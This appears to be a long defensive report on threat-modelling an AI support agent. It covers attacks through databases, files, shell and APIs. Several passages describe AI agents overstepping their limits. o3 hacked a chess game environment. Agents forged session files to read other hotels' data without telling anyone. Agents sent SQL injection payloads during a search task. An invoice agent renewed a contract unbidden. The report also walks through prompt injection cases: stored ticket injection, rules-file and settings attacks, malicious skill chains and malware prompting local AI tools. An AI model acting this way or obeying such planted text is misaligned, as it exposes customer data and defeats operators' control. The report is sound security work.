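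Alibaba Cloud said the text was a measure against automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of calls, and promised to stop returning such prompts. That explanation is incomplete, because the developer could get the same response with a single request, as long as it carried the official tool's identifier. An hour of heavy use beforehand may have caused his setup to be flagged, but The Hacker News found nothing to confirm or rule this out.

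The developer also checked the server's certificate, which was valid, so the text apparently came from Alibaba Cloud and not from a network attacker. The definition of indirect injection that Siu and colleagues propose covers only instructions from sources the system has not authenticated, so read literally, it would exclude these instructions. A threat model avoids this problem if it records each party's position regardless of reputation. Alibaba Cloud published the tool and ran the service behind it, so it could write to the agent's context, whatever its reasons.

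### Whether the agent belongs on the list

The sources of harm so far have all been people or organisations, and analysts disagree about whether to add the agent itself, which can do damage through error or by overreaching in pursuit of a legitimate task. Some, such as Maloyan and Namiot, reserve the threat model for adversaries and leave the agent's own failures to a separate safety analysis. Others, such as nccdavid at NCC Group, count the model as a source of harm. Shahriar and colleagues define a threat model by its adversary, yet their catalogue of threats includes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3, instructed to beat a strong chess program, hacked the game environment in 88% of runs without anyone telling it to cheat.

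Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, describe a case where the line is hard to draw. On 17 June 2026, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website through a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. One request attempted a textbook SQL injection by adding an always-true condition to the number identifying a state, but it failed. The agents seem to have been looking for school statistics to answer a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for web search, and nothing suggests that anyone had asked them to hack. In a similar episode at Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests carried attack payloads, apparently in a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues had the archived requests but not the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they had to infer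 the purpose. They found no case in which the agents obtained non-public information.

The department's engineers can use many of the same controls whether or not there is a motive behind the damage. A parameterised query stops an injection whether a criminal or an overzealous search agent sent it, and a narrower token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion with or without an attacker. The best argument for including the agent in the threat model is that the damage is the same and many of the controls are too. Cases like Cohere's add a practical reason, because an analyst who kept separate documents for attacks and accidents would not know where to record behaviour that might be either.

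The argument for separating errors from attacks is strongest when estimating likelihood. Suppose unusual wording causes the support agent to mishandle one ticket in 5,000, or about one every five days. An attacker who discovers the wording can use it in every ticket they send. The shop can measure the error rate by watching normal work, but it can learn how well the agent resists attack only by having testers search for failures. Errors and attacks can also need different controls. Asking the model to double-check a deletion may catch a slip, but it is weak protection when an attacker has written part of the text the model checks against.

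The shop can therefore list the support agent in the same table of the agent's threat model, as long as it estimates the likelihood for that row separately.

### The support agent's attackers

Suppose 40 tickets a day carry a document someone else wrote, and 12 clerks can add notes to tickets, and the agent reads those notes. A delivery company wrote the lookup script and sends updates to the shop. The agent's connections to the payments, mail and model services are encrypted, and its software checks the services' certificates.

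| Source of harm | How many | Can write | Can observe | Cannot do | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Anyone; 1,000 tickets a day | Tickets, attachments, their own address and order notes | Replies and refunds sent to them | See tool calls; change the system prompt | Undeserved refunds; other people's records |
| Content contributor | Authors of 40 documents a day | The document | Only what the agent sends them | Choose when the agent reads it; see the customer's reply | Customer data, by email |
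| Insider, or a thief with a clerk's login | 12 logins | Notes on any ticket | All tickets and replies | Query the database or issue refunds directly | Refunds to a friend's card; records to sell |
| Tool publisher | 1 delivery company | The lookup script and its results | Everything the agent's operating-system account can read | Install an update without the shop | Customer data; a foothold |
| Network attacker | Anyone on the route to 3 services | Nothing, while encryption holds | Timing and volume of traffic | Read or alter the traffic | Disruption |
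| Model supplier | 1 company | Every tool call and reply | Every prompt, including customers' rows | Exceed the payments company's $200 cap | Data theft or a foothold, if someone tampers with the model |
| The agent, with no attacker | 10,000 tool calls a day | Any tool call | Everything in its context | Exceed the payments company's $200 cap | None; error or overreach |

The first draft of the threat model had no row for the delivery company, which could do the most damage with the least effort. The company's script runs under the agent's operating-system account. After a malicious update, the script could read the payments key and the database owner's password directly from the machine during the next routine delivery lookup, then copy all 200,000 customers' records. The attack would not use prompt injection, so it would succeed even if the model resisted every hostile ticket.

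## How attacks work through database access

Most of the attackers on the shop's list can only write text. The support agent turns text into database queries, and its service account can read all 200,000 customers' records, so the database tool is the most direct route from a malicious ticket to a large theft of customer data.

Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, divides the path from question to answer into four steps. Suppose customer 4471 writes to ask where an order is.

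1. The model classifies the request, which determines the database or tool that will handle it.
2. The model writes a query in SQL, working from a description of the tables in its prompt. Here it asks for the status of every order whose customer number is 4471.
3. The database runs the query and returns the matching rows. The model has no part in this step.
4. The model reads the rows and writes a reply.

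Parameterised queries protect programs in which a programmer writes the command in advance and the customer supplies only the values. In step 2 the model writes the command itself, so a customer can change it without typing any SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a web visitor who asks a chatbot, in plain language, for everything in the users table. The model writes a correct query, and the database runs it because the chatbot's connection is allowed to run any statement on any table.

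*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that translate questions into SQL, recommends parameterised queries, read-only execution and validation of the queries the model produces. These measures stop some attacks, but they may not stop customer 4471 from getting customer 4472's orders. The query for those orders differs from the legitimate one by a single digit. A parameterised query passes that digit to the database safely, a read-only connection permits the query because it only reads data, and the query passes a syntax check. A validator could reject it only if it had the requesting customer's identity from somewhere other than the ticket.

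Developers often put the access rules in the prompt instead. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests models this way, with the user's role and the access policy in the prompt. A perfect score would show only that the model followed the rules during the test, since the database would still run a forbidden query if the model wrote one. Park built a test agent with such rules. It refused a direct request for employee records but complied after the attacker added several invented questions and answers that linked the attacker's own name to the restricted tables.

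### Instructions stored in table cells

Hostile text can be in the names and notes that customers have typed into the database, as well as in the ticket. It can take effect when the agent retrieves it, possibly weeks later and while working for somebody else. An ordinary user in one session can therefore supply content that the agent reads in another.

Park describes a scenario in which an attacker leaves instructions in a feedback or delivery field. When a customer service representative later asks the agent to summarise that customer's purchases, the agent reads the field and emails colleagues a message that looks like a notice from the IT department but links to a malicious site. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a subtler case, in which a planted row leads a recruitment chatbot to tell everyone that there are no job postings. Some agents also search stored text by meaning, using lists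 of numbers that place similar texts close together. Park notes that a planted entry turns up for any question close enough to its title, so one entry can affect many users.

No parser can pick the instructions out of stored text, so *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on agents and databases, treats injection as a data-flow problem. Its informal rule is that unsanitised data should not reach the prompt. A support desk can't follow this rule completely, because every ticket is unsanitised data, but it can follow it in part, for example by giving the agent an order's delivery status without the notes column.

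A large database offers no obvious protection against injection attacks. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested these attacks on agents that query SQL databases and found no consistent relationship between a database's size and the number of queries an attack needed.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, a later report in Trend Micro's research on agents, demonstrates stored injection on a system much like the shop's. The agent reads support tickets from a database and posts replies in a comment thread visible to the customer. The same database holds a table of authentication tokens and API keys that the agent's account can read but customers cannot. The researchers filed a ticket that resembled an internal procedure. The agent followed it, using two database calls to read every token and post them in the comment thread.

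The database connector was supposed to be read-only. Before each query, it opened a read-only transaction, a group of statements that the database treats as a unit. It then passed on the model's text as one string. That string could contain several statements, including one that closed the read-only transaction and another that opened one allowing writes. Datadog Security Labs had already disclosed the flaw in August 2025, but a version containing it stayed on a public download site until early 2026, with more than 100,000 downloads. A database account without write permission would have blocked the write whatever the connector did.

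But that would not have kept the tokens secret if the agent could also email them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledges this limit in the read-only mode of the company's connector for its database service. Supabase also wrapped query results in warnings against following embedded commands, which reduced the risk without eliminating it. The company said no customer had reported a leak through the connector.

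TrendAI's other two demonstrations used agents with legitimate write access. In one, a ticket led the agent to encrypt every customer's email address with the database's encryption function, and the agent then prioritized the ticket as usual. The attack worked on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but newer models have since replaced all six. In the other, hidden text in a passport image led an agent to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record, and those details then appeared on the attacker's confirmation page. TrendAI tried 200 such texts on each of 13 models, and most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked something at least once.

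Trend Micro sells security products and built the target systems itself. Its demonstrations show that the attacks work, but not how many companies run agents this exposed. According to Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an attack might go unnoticed because a firewall finds only ordinary text in the ticket and the audit log records an approved account using approved tools.

### Six systems, 350 attacks

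Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested such attacks on six systems that answer analysts' questions by querying databases and, in most cases, running code. Four are open-source (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two are commercial (Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery conversational agent). The attacker is either an outsider who supplies data or an internal user who writes prompts. Neither can alter the model, the software, the policies or the database system.

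The researchers devised 14 techniques for three goals:

- Hijack, with six techniques, makes the agent do something its policies forbid. The attacker might plant SQL or program code that ends up in a later command, forge a claim about the user's privileges, or prolong a session until the agent stops following a rule from the beginning. Two of the techniques rebuild protected records from many permitted queries, which is possible because, as Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, points out, databases authorise each query separately.
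- Mislead, with four techniques, makes the agent return a wrong answer. The attacker plants false facts in tables or files, or supplies a document that the agent trusts more than the correct source.
- Drain, with four techniques, makes the agent waste computing time or model usage on requests that break no rule.

For each technique, Wang and colleagues wrote five kinds of attack and adapted each to five databases, giving 25 payloads per technique and 350 in total. BigQuery could run only 275 of them because it supports only SQL. The other five systems ran all 350, and DB-GPT ran them again with each of three other models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

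A Hijack attempt counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, and a Mislead attempt if the agent's answer came within 10% of the attacker's chosen figure. A Drain attempt had to use more than five times the normal time or number of tokens. Averaging the published rates over the techniques for each goal gives these attack success rates, as shares of attempts:

| System | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
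|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 23% | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 1% | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery | 14% | 60% | 9% |

DataInterpreter's attack success rates were low because it often failed to connect to the database, not because it was secure.

Databricks blocked all but one of 150 Hijack attempts, often citing the policy it had to follow. It did much worse on the other two goals. When the attacker supplied a forged policy document that looked newer or more complete than the real one, the attack succeeded in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 88% on BigQuery. The BigQuery figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers gave it the poisoned evidence as plain text and skipped its usual extraction step. In the shop example, the forged document would be a supplier's PDF made to look like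 a revised refund policy. Wang and colleagues conclude that both commercial services remain exposed to most Drain techniques. The results support this much better for Databricks than for BigQuery, where the three Drain rates were 12%, 16% and zero.

Changing the model helped more than their summary suggests. They write that a different model redistributes the risk without removing it, and some techniques did become more effective. Planted SQL, for instance, succeeded in 24% of attempts on DB-GPT with its original model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and in 48% with GPT-5.2. But the average across all 14 techniques fell from 36% with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 17% or 18% with each of the three replacements, which is still too high to keep a customer database safe.

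### How far a hijacked agent reached

Wang and colleagues also graded each Hijack attempt by how far its effects spread, on a scale from BR0 to BR4. BR stands for blast radius, which here means what an attack actually reached rather than the most it could reach, as in the shop's inventory. Grading required execution traces, so they graded only attempts on the open-source systems, 150 on each.

| Level | Furthest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA |
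|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR0 | None; the attack failed | 76.0% | 59.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| BR1 | The current response only | 6.7% | 10.7% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| BR2 | Later turns of the session | 8.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| BR3 | The agent's container or sandbox | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BR4 | The host machine, the network or files outside the workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 4.7% |

DB-GPT runs generated code in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files. Seventeen attacks reached the container, but none escaped it. On each of the other three systems, between 4 and 14 attacks reached the host, where some set up scheduled jobs that would keep repeating the attacker's actions.

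Yet DB-GPT also had the highest share of successful hijacks. A container restricts what code can do to the machine, but not queries sent over the agent's legitimate database connection. The scale has a similar limitation, because it ranks technical reach and not the value of the data. If the support agent put all 200,000 customers' records in a single reply, and nothing else changed, the attack would score only BR1.

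### Valid queries that cost too much

Some queries do harm by keeping the database busy, even though they disclose and change nothing. A join combines rows from two tables, and a badly written one can pair every row with every other. Suppose someone asks the support agent to compare each customer with all the others to find similar addresses. A naive query would be valid SQL and use only permitted tables, but it would examine 200,000 × 200,000 pairs, or 40 billion. At ten million pairs a second, it would run for more than an hour, and other customers' requests would have to share the database with it.

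The model usually can't foresee this because it has little information about the tables' sizes or how their values are distributed. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can also exploit the distribution by planting a few heavily repeated values in a column used for joins. Queries that each take little compute can also add up. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to calculate a defect rate in both SQL and Python and make sure the results agree. SQL divides 37 by 1,000 as whole numbers and returns zero, while Python returns 0.037. The agent doesn't recognise the cause and keeps trying to reconcile the results.

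The largest slowdown was on LAMBDA, where attacks that induced expensive queries increased running time 46.2-fold on average. Eight attacks ran past the researchers' 30-minute limit, including one whose query paired each row of one table with every row of another, when both tables had 13.8 million rows. LAMBDA could not cancel an individual query, so the agent stopped responding. The average covers only successful attacks, and the time limit cut the longest ones short.

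If a company pays for its database by usage, an attack raises its bill even if the service stays up, because each request triggers expensive work by the model and the systems behind it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls this economic denial of service. A time limit enforced by the database would end the 40-billion-pair query after a few seconds, regardless of why the model sent it.

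### Whose rows the credential covers

Most of these attacks would be far less serious if the agent's account could read only what the current user may read. A shared service account like the shop's doesn't have that limit.

Many databases offer row-level security, which filters rows according to who is querying them. It helps only if it applies to the agent's account. Willison (2025) discusses an attack on Supabase's connector that the company General Analysis demonstrated. In the attack, a developer's assistant read customers' support messages through an account called service_role, which bypasses row-level security. Supabase replied that its connector does not bypass the protection, but acknowledged that the connection in this case had higher privileges. Both descriptions are accurate, but row-level security did not protect the customers whose data the assistant could read.

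*The Stochastic Deputy* analyses the problem for a database that several tenants share, a tenant being a customer organisation whose data should stay separate from the others'. Baig, Gillani and colleagues studied software that manages hotels, so each tenant is a hotel. They define a stochastic deputy by three conditions:

1. It holds authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which to use.
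2. Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input can lead to different selections.
3. Instructions and data reach it through one channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with its legitimate instructions.

The second condition means that testing cannot prove that the deputy is safe, because successful trials only put a likely upper limit on its failure rate. The third means that telling the deputy to check whose authority it is using won't reliably work.

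Developers commonly give a query tool a tenant parameter, such as a hotel number, and check that the user's credential covers that hotel. With an agent, the model fills in the number. The rows within reach are then:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ₜ∈E(p) Rows(t)

Here p is the user or program the credential represents, E(p) is the set of tenants it covers, and Rows(t) is all the data belonging to tenant t. The large ∪ combines the data of all those tenants. An attacker who controls the agent can reach every row of every hotel the credential covers, even if the task concerned only one hotel.

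### The 373-trial experiment

To test this, the researchers gave agents a credential that covered three hotels and a task at one of them. They compared three designs. The first had a tenant parameter with correct validation. The second removed the parameter and read the hotel from the session. The third kept the parameter and added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations and judged the outcomes from the server's log, not the agents' own accounts.

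In one test, the user claimed to be preparing a comparison and asked for another hotel's figures. With the validated parameter, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. The other 15 trials used three versions of GPT-5.6, which declined.

Calling these 26 cases leaks is debatable, because the credential did cover the other hotel and a real manager might well want such a comparison. The experiment shows that validation checks whether the user may see a hotel's data at some time, but not whether this task needs that data, which is what matters.

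The standing instruction prevented every leak in 33 trials of the same request. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, and it could vary by model. An older GPT model and a Gemini model each obeyed an obvious injection posing as a system directive in all 18 of their trials with the validated parameter, while Claude and GPT-5.6 never did.

Removing the parameter left agents with no accepted way to name another hotel, and in 56 trials of the comparison request the server never served a call that did so. Twelve of those trials still leaked data. The test software stored the session's hotel number in an ordinary file, and the agents could run shell commands on the machine. Five agents wrote a new file naming another hotel, and seven edited the existing one. None of them told the user. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar file locations, so it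 missed all seven edits.

Eleven of the 12 cases involved Gemini and one involved GPT. Claude had the same opportunity but never took it, including in 15 trials designed to test the effect of a shell. Access to a shell therefore allows this kind of forgery but doesn't always lead to it. A designer who can't predict which model will do it has to build the system so that no model can.

The remedy is to keep the tenant's identity in a credential the agent cannot forge. In the hotel company's production system, an identity service signs a token that lists the user's hotels, using a private key the agent never holds. Changing the list invalidates the signature. The server refused all seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credential that the researchers tried. The tool must also not accept a hotel number as a parameter, because an agent with a signed token for three hotels could then choose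 among them.

The filter also has to cover every table in a query. In the hotel database, a returning guest's booking at one hotel may point to a personal record that another hotel created. In the worst-affected relationship between tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's records, so a query that filtered only the bookings would have returned other hotels' guest records.

The filter is safest in the database itself. If the application adds it, any program that opens its own connection can read every tenant's data. That program gets an error instead if the database enforces the filter and the account has no access to the underlying tables. In production, the hotel company still relies on the application to add the filter, and it has tested the database's refusals only on a local copy.

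### One customer per session

Each of the shop's customers is a tenant, so by the formula in *The Stochastic Deputy*, one hostile ticket can reach the whole customer database. To reduce that reach, David C passes on a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. While the agent reads a ticket from customer 4471, for example, it should have access only to what that customer may see.

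The shop can arrange this by having customers log in before they submit a ticket. A service outside the agent's machine then issues a signed token for that one customer, valid only while the ticket is open. The shop replaces the agent's general SQL tool with a few fixed functions, such as one that lists orders and takes no customer number. The database reads the customer's identity from the token and filters every table accordingly, including the recipient's record when an order was a gift. If the customer has not logged in, the database returns no rows.

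A hostile ticket could then reach only one customer's records, which that customer could already see. The request for the neighbour's orders and the comparison of 40 billion pairs would both fail, because the agent would have no function for either. An instruction hidden in an order note could still affect the session of the customer who owns that order, and the agent could still issue refunds and send email.

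This protection would fail if the database owner's password stayed in the configuration file, because the agent could use it to turn the filter off. Each token also needs protection from other sessions, because some agents in the hotel experiment picked up session files from neighbouring trials. If all the shop's sessions ran in one directory, an attacker who altered a script there could collect each new token as it arrived and gain access to the records of up to 1,000 customers a day.

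## How attacks work through files and shell commands

An attacker who alters a script in the support agent's directory no longer needs to fool the model. The script runs whenever the agent uses it for a later ticket, with whatever access the agent has at that moment. Other files are dangerous too if they hold passwords or keys, commands that a program will run, or instructions that a model will read. Anything an attacker writes stays on the disk after the session ends unless somebody removes it.

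What an attacker gains depends on what the agent can do with files:

- **Reading** exposes secrets, which may open other systems. It changes nothing on the disk, so it is easy to miss.
- **Writing** lets the attacker act later, in a session that belongs to someone else and may have more authority.
- **Deleting** destroys data, and also evidence if the agent can reach its own logs.
- **Running commands** includes all of these. A shell, the program that carries out typed commands, can read, write or delete whatever the agent's operating-system account can. It can also start other programs, contact the network and use any ambient authority on the machine.

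### Reading more than the task needs

A leak can begin with an ordinary read operation. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live production passwords and human-resources tokens during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected the system-wide environment variables. It also read entire configuration files repeatedly across ten sessions.

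The vendor behind the case appears to be NordLayer, which TechRadar tagged in the story. NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories because it sells AI Scout, which shows companies the AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use (Udinmwen, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*, 2026). Part of the evidence is the assistant's own admission, which is no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's explanation. But the mechanism is plausible, because a typical file-reading tool returns the whole file, including any passwords, even when the task needs only one setting. The software then sends that text to the model's supplier with every later prompt in the session, and may save it in a log.

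Agents also create files that contain secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks before running most shell commands. If the user selects "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found at least one secret in 1,122 public copies of this file, about 1.1% of the copies it found. Those 1,122 files held 1,379 different secrets, more than a third of them for direct database access. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, though one company confirmed that its key had been live.

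The same file lets matching commands run in later sessions without approval. Anyone who can change a file like this can change what the agent is allowed to do.

### From a planted comment to a later command

The GitHub Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in August 2025 worked this way. Maloyan and Namiot describe four boundaries that a coding assistant should maintain. The user's instructions should outrank outside content (the user-agent boundary), and the agent should treat tool results as data (agent-tool). One tool should not be able to hijack another (tool-tool), and past sessions should not affect the security of the current one (session). The attack crossed all four:

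1. An outsider plants text in a code comment or a public bug report, and a developer asks the assistant to look at it. This crosses no boundary, because reading outside text is part of the job.
2. The text recommends a settings change as part of the fix, and the model follows it. This crosses the agent-tool boundary, because the model treats a tool result as an instruction. It also crosses the user-agent boundary, because the developer never asked for the change.
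3. The file-writing tool saves the new settings, which turn off the approval prompt for other tools. This crosses the tool-tool boundary.
4. In a later session, the software loads those settings and runs a command without asking. This crosses the session boundary.

The third step is the easiest to block, because ordinary code can check whether a write touches a settings file. Preventing the second step depends on the model's judgment. Microsoft's patch requires explicit user action to turn on automatic approval, but it protects only that setting.

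Attackers can also put an injection directly in a "rules file", which some coding assistants read from the repository as trusted instructions. Maloyan and Namiot cite tests of 314 such injections, in which success rates ranged from 41% for establishing persistence to 84% for data theft. The file can also be outside a repository. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package.

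A model may refuse an instruction in a rules file, but it cannot stop a command that the software runs at startup. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that exploits this. It uses a stolen GitHub token to add configuration files for AI coding tools to every repository the victim can change. When another developer opens a copy of the repository in one of those tools, some of the files immediately run a program that steals credentials. The worm had reached 73 Microsoft repositories by June 2026. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that a related worm changes Claude Code's settings so that a command runs at the start of every session.

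An agent that cannot change a repository may still be able to change files that a more privileged job uses. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, used Claude to sort bug reports that anyone on GitHub could submit, and gave it a shell. The sorting job could read the repository's code but not change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built nightly releases. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that an attacker could hide instructions in a report's title to make Claude run code that replaced files in the cache. The nightly job, which held the company's publishing credentials, would then load those files.

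A security researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then deleted the wrong publishing token, and on 17 February someone used the exposed one to release a version of Cline that installed another program, which happened to be harmless. Cline concludes that its setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", and by the same reasoning the shop has given shell access to everyone who can write a ticket.

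### Malware that used the victim's AI tools

An attacker can mislead an agent with outside text, but malicious software already on a computer can give the agent instructions directly, as if it were the user. This happened on 26 August 2025 to people who installed certain packages from Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week.

*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner), Nx's own account of the incident, traces it to a job that checked the titles of proposed code changes. The job pasted each title into a shell command, so the shell would run a command written into a title, much as in SQL injection. The attackers used this to steal Nx's publishing token and release malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours.

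Installing one of these versions ran a script that scanned the computer for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes the prompt, which asked the AI tool to search the disk and list files likely to contain secrets. The malware already had the user's permissions and did not need the AI tool to gain more, but the tool could help identify which files were worth stealing. Strumpflohner says only that the packages tried to use the AI tools, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed to the theft.

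Training a model to put the user's instructions above outside text would not help here, because the model receives the malware's prompt as the user's. Removing the package was not enough. Nx's security advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, told victims to check the files that a shell runs at startup. Strumpflohner gives a command to shut down the computer as an example of a suspicious line in those files.

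### Skills that look harmless one at a time

An agent can also write the misleading file itself. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks spread across several skills, or instruction packages. In its main example, a user asks for a summary of some files and wants the originals kept. One skill has the agent record that the summary is finished and that a source file is approved for cleanup. A later skill has the agent rely on that record to delete the file, so the user gets the summary but loses the original.

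The attacker in this October 2026 study can publish skills, for example on a marketplace, but cannot reach the victim's machine or communicate with the victim. They know the topic of the task, the files the agent starts with and the legitimate skills available. They can test the attack on a copy of the setup and revise the skills where it fails. The agent can write to a project folder, and the user's original request still determines what it may do.

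Dong and colleagues tested five families of attack on six models:

| Attack family | What the agent does for the attacker | Average result across models |
|---|---|---|
| External transfer | Sends a task file outside | 73.3% of attempts succeeded |
| Script acquisition | Downloads and runs a program | 75.3% of attempts succeeded |
| File modification | Deletes an original file | 79.3% of attempts succeeded |
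| Output tampering | Writes content that conflicts with its source | 69.9% of attempts succeeded |
| Work loop | Returns to the start and does more work | 18.33 times the normal token use |

Across the first four families, 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%) succeeded. This rate applies once the malicious skills are available to the agent, so it does not account for the chance that nobody installs them. The user might not notice anything wrong, because on GPT-5.4 the share of the original task's automatic checks that passed changed by only 2.6 percentage points on average.

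The work loop can use many tokens because each return can lead to another. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a cycle that uses c tokens and repeats with probability q is expected to use c/(1 − q) tokens in total. A 90% chance of repeating therefore multiplies expected token use by ten.

A reviewer who reads one skill at a time can easily miss these attacks. The skill that keeps the record looks like routine bookkeeping, and the skill that deletes files appears to require approval first. The danger comes from using the record as proof of approval. Dong and colleagues did not test security scanners themselves, but they cite earlier work that built attacks from skills that had each passed one. They also measured how splitting the instructions across skills affected the success rate. On GPT-5.4, the full chain succeeded in 84.3% of attempts, compared with 17.4% when one skill contained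 all the instructions and 3.5% when a single skill stated the attacker's aim openly. Merging the skills also meant the agent no longer passed information through a shared file, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

The false approval mattered a great deal. When the record said that the action was unauthorised, success on GPT-5.4 fell to 27.0%. Dong and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot reliably detect a false approval from the record and its immediate context alone:

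FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

FA is the probability of allowing a forbidden action, and FD is the probability of refusing a permitted one. P₊ and P₋ describe what the agent is likely to see when the user has permitted the action and when the user has forbidden it. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much P₊ and P₋ differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If P₊ and P₋ are identical, the two error rates add up to one. For example, an agent that allows 30% of deletions will wrongly allow 30% of the forbidden ones and wrongly refuse 70% of the permitted ones. Consulting the original request can help the agent tell the two cases apart, but rereading the record does not.

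When a prompt told the agent to compare files produced by skills with the user's request, the attack still succeeded in 59.1% of attempts on GPT-5.4. The prompt also reduced the share of checks passed on 72 ordinary tasks with no attack, from 86.7% to 56.3%. Dong and colleagues did not let the attacker adapt to the defence, so the 59.1% may be too low. The prompt also left the final decision with the model. Ordinary code in front of the deletion tool could instead refuse to delete any file the user had not listed, though the study did not test this.

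### Sandboxes, path rules and read-only folders

*AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) recommends containing agents with sandboxes, careful handling of credentials and deterministic hooks, which are ordinary code that runs at set points in the agent's work. These controls do not depend on the model's judgment, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Control | What it prevents | How it commonly fails |
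|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, which runs commands in a restricted environment | Commands reaching the rest of the machine | Someone mounts a secret inside it, and the network is open |
| Path allow-list, which limits a file tool to approved folders | The tool opening files elsewhere | A symbolic link leads out of the folder, or the agent uses a shell instead |
| Read-only mount, which makes the operating system refuse writes to a folder | Programs changing the scripts and settings in it | Secrets in it remain readable, or a link in it points to a writable file |

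An attacker doesn't need to escape from a sandbox that already contains what they want, such as a database password and a network route to the database.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. Suppose a file tool accepts only paths inside `/work`, and a link called `/work/notes` points to `/home/agent/keys`. That path passes the check, but the operating system follows the link and opens the keys. The link can arrive with an untrusted repository, so the attacker may not need to create it on the machine. The tool should therefore work out the real path before checking it. It must also make sure it opens the same file it checked, because another program could change the link in between.

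Open network access weakens all three controls. The agent can send out any secret it can read, and it can download a new script to a temporary folder even if it cannot change the installed ones. Restricting outbound connections to approved addresses helps, but attackers can also send stolen data through approved services. The Nx malware uploaded the data it stole to GitHub, which many developers' machines need to access.

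### The support agent's directory

Suppose the shop's directory holds 60 files, and the day's 1,000 tickets require only one of them, the delivery-lookup script, which the agent runs for 400 tickets. At present, one hostile ticket could get the agent to alter that script. If engineers compare the directory with the copy on their separate server once a week, the altered script could run 2,800 times before they notice.

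The shop can give each ticket its own sandbox, with the lookup script in a read-only folder and an empty scratch folder that the software deletes when the ticket closes. The other 59 files stay outside, including the one with the database owner's password. The shop can also move the payments key from the environment variable to a separate service. It can replace the agent's shell with a function that accepts a tracking number, checks that it contains only digits and passes it to the script as a separate value, which avoids the mistake in Nx's title check. The script runs under its own account, cannot read the customer's session token and can contact only the delivery company.

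A hostile ticket could then not permanently change any of the 60 files. A malicious update from the delivery company would still run 400 times a day, but it could read no passwords or payment keys, only tracking numbers that the company already has. It could still return a false delivery status or plant an instruction in its results, and the model would read those results while it was able to issue refunds and send email.

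## How attacks work through APIs and delegated credentials

The support agent issues refunds and sends email through APIs that other companies run. When it refunds the broken kettle, the payments company receives an order reference, an amount of $35, a card to credit and the shop's payments key. The company checks that the key is genuine, that it permits refunds and that the amount is no more than $200. If a hostile ticket leads the agent to send $200 to a stranger's card, the request passes the same checks, because nothing in it records why the agent made it.

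OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. Company policy may allow both the vendor and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. The payment service can check the vendor and the amount, but not what task the company gave the agent.

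### Keys, tokens and scopes

An API key is a fixed string that works for anyone who has a copy, normally until somebody cancels it. The Railway token in the PocketOS deletion worked this way, and so do the shop's payments and mail keys.

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for delegating access, which lets a person give a program limited use of an account without handing over the password. Suppose a clerk wants an agent to read their work calendar:

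1. The agent's software sends the clerk to the calendar provider's login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The clerk logs in there and approves the list.
3. The provider issues an access token, which the software attaches to each request.
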